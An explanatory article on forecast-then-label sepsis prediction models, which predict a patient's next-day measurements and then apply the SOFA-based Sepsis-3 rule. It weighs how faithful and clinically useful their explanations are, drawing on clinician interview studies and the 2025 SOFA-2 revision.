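# Forecast-then-label models in medicine: are their explanations faithful, and do they help physicians?

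## Sepsis scores, forecasts and faithful explanations

A forecast-then-label model makes a clinical prediction in two steps. A trained program, the forecaster, first predicts a patient's future measurements, such as blood pressure or creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). A fixed calculation, the label rule, then turns the predicted measurements into a diagnosis or a severity score. The rule comes from a published medical definition and needs no training. Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024) proposed this design for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*. They argue that physicians can interpret the predictions directly because they can read the forecast measurements behind each label.

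The more common design is direct label prediction, in which researchers train a model to output the future diagnosis itself. The model gives a physician a label or a probability but no intermediate measurements. Explaining that output requires a separate method, applied after training, that estimates which inputs mattered.

### What an intensive care record contains

An intensive care record is mostly blank when laid out as a table with a row for each hour of the stay and a column for each quantity staff might record. Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation throughout the day, but bilirubin and platelet counts require blood samples, which staff take only occasionally.

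Most of the experiments on forecasting and sepsis use two public databases of US hospital records. MIMIC-III holds data on more than 40,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. eICU covers more than 200,000 stays at over 200 hospitals. From MIMIC-III, Staniek and colleagues kept 131 variables and 44,858 adult stays of at least 24 hours. When they sorted the measurements into hourly bins, 89.08% of the cells were empty, as were 89.85% for eICU, with 98 variables.

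Some variables are missing far more often than others. In MIMIC-III, heart rate, breathing rate, the blood pressures and oxygen saturation are each missing in under 15% of hours, but 101 of the 131 variables are missing in more than 90% of hours, including 42 that are missing in more than 99%. Many of the variables are drugs and fluids, so a missing value can mean either that nobody gave the treatment or that nobody took the measurement.

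A standard neural network needs a table with no blanks, so the Heidelberg group filled each blank with the variable's average and added a second table marking which cells held real observations. When an hour contained several readings of a variable, they kept only the first, discarding 17.73% of the MIMIC-III data points. The forecaster produces a value for every variable in each of the next 24 hours, including laboratory values that staff may never measure.

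### Sepsis-3 and the SOFA score

Most of this work uses Sepsis-3 as its label. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Two intensive care societies convened the 19-member task force that produced this definition. No test detects a dysregulated response, and sepsis has no gold-standard diagnostic test, so the task force supplied criteria that hospitals can compute: suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. In its analysis of hospital records, the task force counted infection as suspected when staff had sent a body fluid for culture and given antibiotics.

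European intensive care specialists drew up the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) at a 1994 conference in Versailles and published it in 1996, according to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a 2023 article on whether the score needed an update. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. Singer and colleagues reproduce the thresholds below. A patient whose measurement is better than the 1-point threshold scores 0 for that organ.

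| Organ system | Measurement | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio (PaO2/FiO2), mmHg | <400 | <300 | <200 with breathing support | <100 with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets, thousands per µL | <150 | <100 | <50 | <20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | >12.0 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure (MAP), mmHg, or drug dose, µg/kg/min | MAP <70 | Dopamine <5, or any dobutamine | Dopamine 5.1–15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine ≤0.1 | Dopamine >15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine >0.1 |
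| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (3–15, 15 is fully alert) | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | <6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL, or urine, mL/day | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine <500 | >5.0, or urine <200 |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. The drugs in the circulation row support the heart and blood pressure. Because the SOFA score includes these drugs, it depends partly on what physicians did, and a forecaster that predicts a patient's score has to predict some of the treatment along with the illness.

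A label rule of this kind is fixed once it is programmed, but the programmer must first make some choices. The published table assigns no score to a bilirubin of exactly 12.0 or a creatinine of exactly 5.0, and it gives no rule for an organ with no measurement. Staniek and colleagues gave such an organ 0 points, the same as a healthy one, and ignored the type of mechanical ventilation when scoring the lungs.

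### The 2025 revision

SOFA-2, a revised score, appeared in October 2025 and does change the thresholds. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, combined expert voting with data on about 3.3 million intensive care patients in nine countries. The six organ systems and the 0 to 24 range survive. Nearly everything inside them has moved:

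- The oxygen ratio now earns points at 300, 225, 150 and 75 or below, in place of the old limits of 400, 300, 200 and 100.
- Platelet counts earn 3 points at 80 or below and 4 points at 50 or below. The old limits were 50 and 20.
- Bilirubin up to 3.0 earns only 1 point.
- The circulation score adds the doses of norepinephrine and epinephrine together, with steps at 0.2 and 0.4.
- Four kidney points go to patients who receive dialysis or similar treatment, or who meet the criteria for it.
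- Drug treatment for delirium earns 1 brain point even in a fully alert patient.

The same blood sample can score differently under SOFA and SOFA-2. A platelet count of 60 goes from 2 points to 3, and a bilirubin of 2.5 drops from 2 points to 1. When Ranzani and colleagues scored 289,000 eICU patients both ways, the total stayed the same for 49%, fell for 40% and rose for 11%. SOFA-2 also scores a missing value as 0 on the first day and afterwards carries the last observation forward, on the reasoning that staff who do not repeat a test probably think the patient is stable.

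The Sepsis-3 criterion is still a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, but SOFA-2 slightly changes what the points mean. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied the criterion with each version to 74,615 patients with suspected infection. The two versions agreed for 89.62% of patients, while 6.84% met the criterion only with SOFA-2 and 3.54% only with the original score. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues advised using both versions until experts agree on updated sepsis criteria. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, also recommend scoring both during the transition. The Heidelberg experiments use the original score.

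A revision like this is a fair test of one advantage the Heidelberg group claims for its design. A direct label model trained on the old labels must be retrained on new ones. With forecast-then-label, a programmer can in principle swap the rule without changing the forecaster, provided the forecaster already predicts every variable the new rule uses. The group's MIMIC-III list includes oxygen saturation and mechanical ventilation, which both matter more in SOFA-2, but not extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (using a machine to oxygenate the blood outside the body), which SOFA-2 scores.

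### Two routes from the record to the label

Hospitals seldom write down the hour sepsis began, so researchers make training labels by running the Sepsis-3 calculation over the later part of each record. A direct label model therefore learns to predict the output of a formula its developers already know, without computing the formula's inputs. Staniek and colleagues proposed predicting the inputs and then running the formula.

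```
Direct label prediction
measurements, hours 1–24 → trained model → sepsis label

Forecast-then-label
measurements, hours 1–24 → forecaster → measurements, hours 25–48


→ label rule → sepsis label
```

In the second route, the label rule computes one SOFA score from the real measurements of the first 24 hours and another from the forecasts for the next 24. It returns "sepsis" if the second score exceeds the first by 2 or more and physicians suspect an infection. The rule takes the suspicion of infection from the record, where it is identified by a combination of antibiotics and blood cultures beginning within the first day after admission. The forecasts cover only organ function.

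*Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) gives a worked example of a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection. On the first day, his Glasgow score is 11 (2 points), his lowest mean arterial pressure is about 55 (1 point) and his oxygen ratio is 200 (2 points). Platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and urine output all score 0, so the total is 5. The forecast for the second day changes only the kidney score, which rises from 0 to 4 because urine output falls from 1,095 mL to 150 mL. This brings the total to 9, and because the rise of 4 exceeds the threshold, the label is sepsis.

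The case also shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. Singer and colleagues let clinicians assume a baseline of 0 for a patient with no known earlier organ trouble. If this man had none, his score of 5 met the criteria on the first day. The Heidelberg version uses the first day as the baseline and looks for a further rise, so it predicts deterioration during the stay. Both are legitimate ways to program Sepsis-3, and a physician who reads "sepsis" on a screen would need to know which one produced it. Staniek and colleagues consider it an advantage of their design that such choices are visible in the label rule rather than hidden in the training labels, as they are in a direct label model.

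Their 2024 title refers to causes and effects. The "causes" are the clinical measurements and the "effect" is the label, which the definition computes from the measurements. A urine output of 150 mL causes a kidney score of 4 in the sense that the table assigns that score to that output. Neither the forecast nor the rule addresses what made the man's kidneys fail.

The 2025 paper calls the forecaster inductive and the label rule deductive. The forecaster's outputs are at best probable, but the label rule gives a score that is certain if the measurements are right. All the uncertainty about the patient's organs therefore comes from the forecast, and the label rule carries it into the score without adding any.

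The main claim of Staniek and colleagues (2024) is that this structure makes the method "straightforwardly interpretable to clinical practitioners", since physicians can inspect the forecast values, whereas other models require after-the-fact explanation. They added that applying the definition to forecasts leaves "no room for shortcut learning", in which a model exploits an accidental clue in the data. They base these claims on the method's design. Their experiments measure forecasting error and the accuracy of the resulting scores and labels, and no physicians took part. The fixed rule also separates their method from concept bottleneck models, which also predict meaningful quantities first but usually learn the step from those quantities to the label.

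### Three questions about an explanation

"Interpretable" can mean several things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the criteria for a good explanation separate. The most useful distinction is between faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed, and plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a direct label model has learned that patients whose physicians order many tests tend to be septic, and a separate method attributes its alarm to rising creatinine. An intensive care physician would find that explanation convincing, even though the model was actually responding to the number of tests.

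Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet. This suits a two-step model well, because an explanation may describe one step exactly and the other hardly at all.

For forecast-then-label models, the claim of direct interpretability runs together three questions that need different evidence.

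For the 75-year-old man, the explanation would be roughly that the label is sepsis because the forecast urine output is 150 mL, which adds 4 kidney points. This explanation is faithful to the model if the program really used that number to reach the label. In an intervention test, someone changes the 150 to 600 by hand, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the kidney score returns to 0 and the label to "no sepsis", as the table requires. The test doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at 150 mL, which is equally part of what the model computed and which a physician may well want to know.

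Researchers can check whether the forecast was true of the patient against the next day's record. If the man goes on to produce 900 mL of urine, the explanation was a correct account of a wrong prediction. In their 2025 paper, Staniek and colleagues distinguish derivation correctness, which is whether each step follows from the one before by the medical rule, from value correctness, which is whether the numbers match what staff later measured. They treat derivation correctness as a measure of faithfulness. Researchers can score value correctness only where somebody took a measurement, which is about one cell in nine in the MIMIC-III table. Even a perfect forecast would establish only that the patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. No available test can confirm whether he has the dysregulated response that the definition describes.

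A model's structure and its accuracy on old records can't show whether its explanations help physicians. A faithful explanation of an accurate forecast may still be useless to a physician who was already watching the patient's urine output. A wrong forecast given in familiar units may be more persuasive than a bare probability, and therefore do more harm. Testing whether explanations help requires having physicians work through cases with and without them, and measuring whether they make better decisions and notice when the forecast is wrong.

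## What clinicians ask for in interviews and surveys

Researchers who build explanations for medical models seldom ask clinicians about them. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explanation methods, of which almost 60% had no evaluation and only 8% had a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field. The existing interviews and surveys are mostly small and cover designs other than forecast-then-label. But they record what clinicians say they want to know when a model raises an alarm, and a list of forecast measurements would meet some of those requests much better than others.

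Most of what clinicians ask for was on record by 2019. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviewers asked intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and emergency staff to imagine a high urgency score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements lay behind the alarm, how the patient's state had changed, how certain the model was and what they could do in response. They saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to colleagues and patients.

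The interview guide probably shaped some of these answers. It included direct questions about whether the top measurements behind a prediction would be useful and whether knowing the model's confidence would change the clinician's reaction. Most of the ten clinicians also already knew about research on such models or took part in it. Still, they saw little use for another idea in the guide, showing similar past patients, in units where they have minutes to act.

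### Which measurement drove the alert

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practice to surgery, for about half an hour each. The clinicians received a sheet beforehand with a toy example and three kinds of explanation. Feature importance used a bar for each input to show how much it raised or lowered the prediction. A counterfactual gave the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. The third kind was a set of weighted if-then rules that were themselves the model.

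Most interviewees preferred feature importance because they could take it in at a glance, though some said they already knew the format. Its simplicity also made them suspicious. One asked "is it really then that simple?", and another found such a chart almost unbelievable for a complex decision. Rules made a prediction more believable and gave a sense of control, but two interviewees thought a long list of them would be too complicated to use on the spot.

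Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, made a similar comparison with fixed examples from a prototype still under development. They showed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist a warning that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen, which a model had computed from seven blood values of a real patient. Twelve of the 15 ranked the feature importance chart first, and ten said it matched what they would have expected. Ten ranked a rule with two thresholds last. The internist said of it, "I already knew that. I don't need the AI to restate it."

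A forecast-then-label model answers this first question exactly for the label. For the 75-year-old man in the earlier example, a physician would see that a forecast urine output of 150 mL added 4 kidney points. The format would also suit intensive care staff. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. One doctor described going through the charts "totting up organ systems", and suggested a flag to show which organs were holding up a patient's discharge. The SOFA score already gives separate points for each organ system.

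However, the internist's complaint also applies to the label rule. Any intensive care physician knows that 150 mL of urine in a day is a bad sign. The physician doesn't know why the model forecasts it, and the list of forecasts doesn't include the earlier measurements that led to that forecast.

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. Each clinician saw three sets of example forecasts, plotted against the true heart rate with other vital signs for context. The researchers picked one set at random, one with an existing selection method and one with their own method, which looks for important and varied episodes. The clinicians felt they understood how the model behaved in general, but the forecast values alone did not satisfy them as an explanation. To understand a particular forecast, they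 also wanted feature importance or the model's weights. Three people are very few, but this is the closest any of these studies comes to a forecast-then-label display.

### When the measurement changed

One of the Bristol doctors said that deciding when a patient can leave intensive care is "all about the trend". A nurse in the same study added that a blood pressure that is normal for most people is quite abnormal for some groups of patients, so a single reading means little without the patient's history. The German cardiologists also wanted to see trends in the feature importance chart, which showed one value per blood test. One of them said that an 83% risk was not very informative, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

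*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Ten of the 14 wanted the tool to show information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs, instead of routine facts like the length of stay.

*Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, an article from the trade outlet HealthManagement.org, summarizes a larger study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026). The study compared three ways of showing change over time, using 206 clinicians recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The model used the previous six hours of data to estimate the risk that a patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour. About 55% of the clinicians preferred a heatmap, 30% a force plot (which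 shows inputs pushing the risk up or down) and 15% a bar chart. The heatmap was the format that showed the patient's actual measurements and their contributions to the risk in a single view.

A hospital could display a list of hourly forecasts as a continuation of the patient's chart. *Tell me something interesting* (Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues, 2022) studied what intensive care clinicians need from prediction models, and found that they wanted different targets and timescales from those in current use. *Aiming for Relevance* (Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit, 2024) reports that the clinicians in that study valued a vital sign forecast most when it showed a value outside the normal range, a clear trend or a sudden departure from the trend.

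The 2024 paper turns these preferences into formulas for scoring a forecaster. The one for departures from the trend is:

```
cost = (expected slope − actual slope)² × |actual value − forecast value|
```

The expected slope is the slope of the patient's recent readings. If a patient's blood pressure has been steady at 75 and then falls to 65, the expected slope is 0 and the actual slope is −5 per step. A forecaster that predicted 75 has an error of 10 and receives a penalty of 5² × 10 = 250. If the slopes had matched, an error of 10 would have carried no penalty. The clinicians had often mentioned surprise, but the 2022 study had not measured how much they valued it, so the researchers chose the exact form of this penalty themselves. Three residents and a nurse later marked the stretches of heart rate recordings that they considered important to predict. Models trained with the new penalties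 did better on those stretches than a model trained only to reduce average error.

The Bristol clinicians asked for a basic summary with more detail behind a click. A full list of forecasts would be far too long for that summary, since the Heidelberg forecaster predicts 131 variables over 24 hours, or 3,144 numbers. A physician would want to see the few that depart from what the chart already suggests. Reducing the list to SOFA points would make it short enough but remove the trend within the day. The forecaster's hourly steps are also a little coarse, since the clinicians in the 2022 study wanted vital signs in half-hour steps.

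The Toronto clinicians asked for the change in the patient that had produced the prediction, which is more specific than a trend. A forecast of falling urine output shows a predicted change, but it doesn't show which earlier change led to the forecast.

### How sure the model is and what data it learned from

Clinicians in the Toronto, Dutch and Australian interviews asked for a measure of certainty. The Toronto clinicians, tired of false alarms, suggested that the tool alert them only when the model's certainty was very high. Six of the 14 Australian interviewees wanted to know the level of certainty or the potential for bias, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence".

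A list of single forecast values gives no measure of certainty, and the label rule can make a small difference look decisive. A forecast urine output of 190 mL scores 4 kidney points and one of 210 mL scores 3, but the physician can't tell from either number whether 600 mL, which would score none, was almost as likely. A forecaster that gives a range for each measurement would largely meet clinicians' request for a measure of certainty, but developers would have to add this to the design.

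About half of the Dutch interviewees also wanted background on the model, such as its training and test data, sample size and validation method. Röber and colleagues found the same request in earlier interviews. In a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, pathologists who tried an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer asked what data it was trained on and how cautious its judgments tended to be. Medical practitioners interviewed by Naiseh and colleagues in 2023 asked how recent the model was and wanted more guidance on how to read its explanations.

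Clinicians can't answer these questions from forecast values. For example, users of a forecaster trained on MIMIC-III should know that all of its training patients were treated at a single hospital more than a decade ago, but they can't learn this from its forecasts. The developers have to supply this information separately, as they would for a direct label model. It may matter more to some clinicians than any explanation of a single case. A third of the Dutch interviewees said they would trust a device once it had been tested and certified, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works.

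### What to do next

Clinicians want explanations that help them decide what to do, but they disagree about whether a model should recommend actions. One Bristol doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the evidence and decide alone, but some of the Australian clinicians wanted the tool to suggest tests. Alerts often lead to no action. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers evaluated 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. In that survey, 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said that an alert had changed how they managed the patient.

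Forecast measurements would help physicians decide what to examine. A physician who expects the kidneys to fail can examine them sooner, which a sepsis label alone would not suggest. The forecasts don't show which treatment would prevent the failure, and they may lead a physician to correct the number without treating its cause. The German cardiologists saw this danger in counterfactuals. In their example, the predicted risk would fall if the patient's hemoglobin were higher, and one cardiologist warned that this might lead somebody to give a blood transfusion, which would have been wrong.

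The SOFA score is based partly on drug doses, so some of the forecasts are of the treatment a patient will receive. A hurried reader could mistake a forecast of norepinephrine for advice to give it.

Some of the information clinicians use to make decisions never enters the record. The Bristol group stressed the value of looking at the patient from the end of the bed, for instance to judge whether someone with delirium is safe to move. Nine of the Australians wanted alerts to account for the patient's history and other illnesses. A forecaster could use any of this information that the hospital records, but a list of forecast SOFA measurements would not show it.

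### What respondents cannot see

One exercise in the Australian interviews shows the limits of this evidence. The researchers presented a correct alert for a patient with two explanations, generated by different after-the-fact methods and naming three factors each. One explanation listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the main factor, while the other omitted it. For another patient, both explanations included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

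The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. That is sensible at the bedside, but it means clinicians in an interview study can easily accept an unfaithful explanation. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and a neonatal doctor favored one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Such agreement measures how plausible an explanation is. Even the researchers' own standard, a match with the vital sign that triggered the alarm, is based on what happened to the patient and does not show what the model computed.

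In the intubation survey, clinicians liked the heatmap best but read it least accurately. They answered 76% of questions correctly with it, compared with 90% with the bar chart and 92% with the force plot. Comprehension scores, like preferences, don't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A careful reader could have answered every question correctly even if the contributions in the charts had been invented.

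Clinicians' stated preferences also depend on which explanations they are offered. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed clinicians about four ways of explaining predictions made from intensive care admission notes: word scores from a method called LIME, highlighted passages, similar patients, and rationales written by a language model. The survey didn't include a table of forecast measurements, so we can't infer from it how clinicians would have ranked one.

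The three clinicians who looked at the heart rate forecaster called it "good" and trustworthy after every set of examples, including the random set, which taught them very little. But one of them noticed that it relied heavily on the three most recent readings, which matched an actual setting in the model. An attentive reader can therefore learn something true about a forecaster by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, and an opinion survey would not show this.

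Eini Porat and colleagues measured that kind of knowledge directly, though with students and stock prices. Their 103 participants studied six example forecasts and then tried to pick out the same model's predictions from three candidates, so the correct answer depended on what the model does. Participants who had seen examples chosen by the new method were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the existing method and 33% for guessing. The difference between the two methods could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

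## What follows from the design alone

Clinicians can like an unfaithful explanation, so surveys of their preferences can't show whether a list of forecasts describes what a model computed. We can answer that question for the step from forecasts to label by reasoning from the design, without an experiment. This reasoning holds only under certain conditions, which a real system can easily break, and it doesn't cover how the forecaster produces its forecasts.

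### The argument in symbols

Call the patient's record for hours 1 to 24 x. Let c stand for the measurements in that record that the SOFA score uses, and s for suspected infection, which is 1 if physicians suspect one and 0 if they don't. The forecaster g and the label rule r then work like this:

```
v = g(x)            forecast measurements, hours 25–48
y = r(c, v, s)      label

r(c, v, s) = sepsis       if SOFA(v) − SOFA(c) ≥ 2 and s = 1
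             no sepsis    otherwise
```

The forecaster is a neural network whose weights come from training, while the rule is plain arithmetic on each day's worst values.

Suppose a screen shows a physician c, v and s along with the text of the rule. The program computed the label from exactly this information, so the physician can recompute it by hand and work out what it would have been with a higher creatinine or a lower platelet count. Two patients with the same c, v and s get the same label, even if the rest of their records differ. The explanation of this step is therefore completely faithful, and an intervention test on it could reveal only a programming error.

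A direct label model computes y = f(x) using a learned function f, with no intermediate forecast v. Any explanation of f short enough to read at the bedside leaves something out, and researchers have to test how much.

### When the argument holds

The label rule has to be fixed and public. Developers of concept bottleneck models usually train the step from concepts to label. They could print the learned weights if there were few of them, but a physician couldn't check those weights against a published definition. In their 2025 paper, Staniek and colleagues themselves gave up the fixed rule and trained a language model to write out the forecasts and scoring steps as text, so they had to measure how faithfully it followed the rule.

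The developers must also keep the label out of the forecaster's training, as Staniek and colleagues did with the 2024 forecaster. They trained it to minimize the squared difference between forecast and actual measurements, counting only the cells where staff had measured something. That formula does not include the sepsis label. If it did, training could push the creatinine forecast up whenever a patient looked likely to become septic, regardless of how creatinine itself was going to change. The label step would still be faithful in a narrow sense, since the rule would still use the number on the screen. But because of this leakage, the number would no longer be a forecast of creatinine, and it would mislead a physician who read it as one.

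The screen has to show every value that the rule uses. The SOFA score uses 15 of the 131 variables in the MIMIC-III version, plus the patient's weight, because it counts drug doses per kilogram. The 131 variables include mean blood pressure, but the Heidelberg rule recalculates the mean from the systolic and diastolic pressures. A forecaster predicts all three separately, so the forecast mean may differ from the recalculated one. For example, if it forecast a pressure of 110 over 47, the usual formula would give a mean of 68, which scores 1 point, even if the forecast of the mean itself was 72, which would score 0. A screen that showed the 72 would be showing a forecast that wasn't used to produce the label.

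The last condition concerns missing values. The 2024 rule gives an organ 0 points when there is no measurement to score, so the total can rise even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. For example, a patient with a suspected infection might have a steady bilirubin of 2.5 that nobody tests on the first day. The liver scores 0 for that day. The forecaster still produces a bilirubin value for the second day, and if it correctly forecasts 2.5, the liver scores 2. The total has then risen by 2, and the label is sepsis. A physician who saw only the forecast would probably suspect new liver trouble, but one who also saw "no bilirubin on day 1, scored as 0" would order the test.

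The 2025 version instead carries a missing value forward from the previous day. Either convention is defensible, but a physician needs to know which one the program uses. The 2026 commentary *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* praises the revised score for replacing individual judgment with explicit rules on such points. For instance, when nobody has taken an arterial blood sample, users can score the lungs from oxygen saturation.

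When the researchers in the 2024 experiments compared forecast and actual SOFA scores, they left out forecasts of values that were not measured on the second day. That makes sense for grading a forecaster on old records, but a hospital could not do the same, because nobody at the bedside on the first day knows which tests staff will run on the second. A working system would need another way to handle these forecasts, so its label rule would differ from the one in the experiments.

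### The example patient, recomputed

The 75-year-old man from the 2025 paper shows how the label step works. His values for both days are as follows:

| Organ system | First day | Points | Second day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Glasgow score 11 | 2 | Glasgow score 11 | 2 |
| Circulation | Mean pressure 55.3, no drugs | 1 | Mean pressure 65.3, no drugs | 1 |
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio 200 | 2 | Oxygen ratio 200 | 2 |
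| Clotting | Platelets 310 | 0 | Platelets 310 | 0 |
| Liver | Bilirubin 1 | 0 | Bilirubin 1 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Urine 1,095 mL, creatinine 0.4 | 0 | Urine 150 mL, creatinine 0.4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **9** |

Five of the six organ scores stay the same, so the label depends entirely on the kidneys. Changing the urine forecast by hand and leaving everything else alone gives:

| Forecast urine output | Kidney points | Second-day total | Rise | Label |
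|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mL | 4 | 9 | 4 | Sepsis |
| 250 mL | 3 | 8 | 3 | Sepsis |
| 600 mL | 0 | 5 | 0 | No sepsis |

The difference between 150 and 250 mL changes the score but not the label. The label depends on whether the forecast is below 500 mL. The SOFA table has no 1-point or 2-point level for urine, so falling below 500 mL adds 3 points at once, which is enough for sepsis without any change in another organ. "The label is sepsis because the forecast urine output is below 500 mL" is therefore a better explanation than one that cites the 150 mL and its 4 points. Both are faithful, but only from the first can a physician see how wrong the forecast would have to be for the label to change.

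Staniek and colleagues built the text in this example from hospital records to train their language model, so the second-day urine output of 150 mL is the answer a forecaster ought to give, rather than a trained forecaster's output. That figure may be low because the record is incomplete. Urine output is summed over the day, so if the man's record stopped a few hours into the second day, the total would be low even with healthy kidneys. Apart from blood pressure and urine, every second-day value in the table is identical to the first-day value, as would happen if staff had not repeated the tests and the earlier values were carried forward. The unchanged creatinine therefore can't rule out an incomplete record, since it may be the first day's result.

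The published example doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the patient's kidneys were failing or his records were faulty. A screen that marked carried-forward values and showed how many hours of urine were collected would let a physician see the problem quickly. Even without those details, the arithmetic is correct and the explanation of the label step is faithful.

### Why the forecast was 150 mL

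Suppose now that a forecaster did produce the 150 mL, which the label rule simply takes as given.

For each hour of the first day, the 2024 forecaster receives 262 numbers: 131 values and 131 markers for whether staff measured them. It predicts the second day one hour at a time, using each predicted hour as input for the next. The forecast for the final hour therefore depends on 23 earlier forecasts as well as the record. The model uses millions of learned weights to compute the predicted urine output from the record, and the list of forecasts shows none of them.

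The model could forecast the same 150 mL for many different reasons. It may have responded to a fall in the man's urine output over the afternoon, to his low blood pressure, or to which measurements staff chose to take, which the markers show. In each case, v, the label and the explanation on the screen would be the same. A physician would trust the forecast more in the first two cases than in the third, but has no way to tell them apart.

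The claim by Staniek and colleagues that their method leaves no room for shortcut learning is correct only for the label rule, which can't respond to anything outside the definition. The forecaster can still exploit accidental clues in the data, and the rule converts the resulting forecasts into a label as usual. For example, if nurses at one hospital check urine more often when they are worried about a patient, a forecaster can learn to predict low urine output from the frequency of the checks.

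The forecaster learns only from cells where staff measured something, so its bilirubin value for 3 p.m. is best read as the value to expect if somebody tested bilirubin at that hour. Because staff tend to order tests for patients who worry them, the forecast may be too pessimistic for a patient nobody thinks to test.

The design largely just moves the opaque part of the computation from the label to the forecast. The labeling rule is arithmetic that an intensive care physician already knows, and nearly all the difficulty of the prediction lies in the forecasting, especially for urine output, which the 2025 models forecast to within 5% in fewer than one case in five.

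But moving the opaque part has practical advantages. A physician who knows that the man's catheter was blocked all morning can dispute a forecast urine output of 150 mL, replace the number and rerun the rule. A sepsis probability of 70% is harder to dispute. The next day, staff can compare each forecast with what happened and learn, for example, that the model is reliable for platelets and poor for urine. With a direct label model, they can check only the label.

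### Suspected infection is an input

Sepsis-3 defines sepsis by infection as well as organ scores. First10EM, an emergency medicine blog, quotes a caution from the task force that SOFA is not "intended to be a stand-alone definition of sepsis". The Heidelberg models take infection from the record instead of predicting it, so the line "infection suspected" in the explanation for the 75-year-old man would only repeat what his physicians already think.

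When s is 0, the rule returns "no sepsis" regardless of the forecasts. A physician who has not thought of infection could therefore see forecasts of six failing organs beside a reassuring label. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, advise considering the possibility of an underlying infection whenever organ dysfunction is unexplained. The forecasts would be much more useful than the label here. This problem could not appear in the 2024 sepsis results because the researchers computed them only for patients with a suspected infection.

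The program also simplifies the link between the infection and the SOFA score. The published criteria require a rise in the score "consequent to the infection", meaning that the infection caused it, but the label rule checks only that both are present. Suppose a patient receives antibiotics for a mild chest infection, and then their kidneys fail because of a blocked ureter. The rule returns "sepsis", and the explanation correctly describes how it reached that label. Even with more forecasts on the screen, a physician would still have to judge whether the infection caused the kidney failure.

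### What the measurements cause

The "causes" in the title of the 2024 paper are causes only within the computation of the label. A physician is likely to read the word in its medical sense, and in that sense the title nearly reverses cause and effect. According to Singer and colleagues, an infection provokes a dysregulated response, which damages organs. Damaged kidneys then produce less urine. Low urine output is therefore an effect of sepsis, and the label is the definition's name for a group of such effects.

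The difference between determining the label and causing the illness matters when someone tries to change the outcome. Furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water, is one of the 131 variables. If a dose of it raised the 75-year-old man's urine output from 150 to 600 mL, his kidney score would fall to 0 and his label would change to "no sepsis", but his infection and his body's response to it would be unchanged. Urine output affects the label only because the label's definition uses it, just as a mark of 49 is a fail in an exam with a pass mark of 50.

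The cutoffs that define a label can also change. Singer and colleagues state that experts chose the SOFA variables and cutoffs by consensus. The 2025 revision changed many of them, though a given platelet count is no more dangerous than before.

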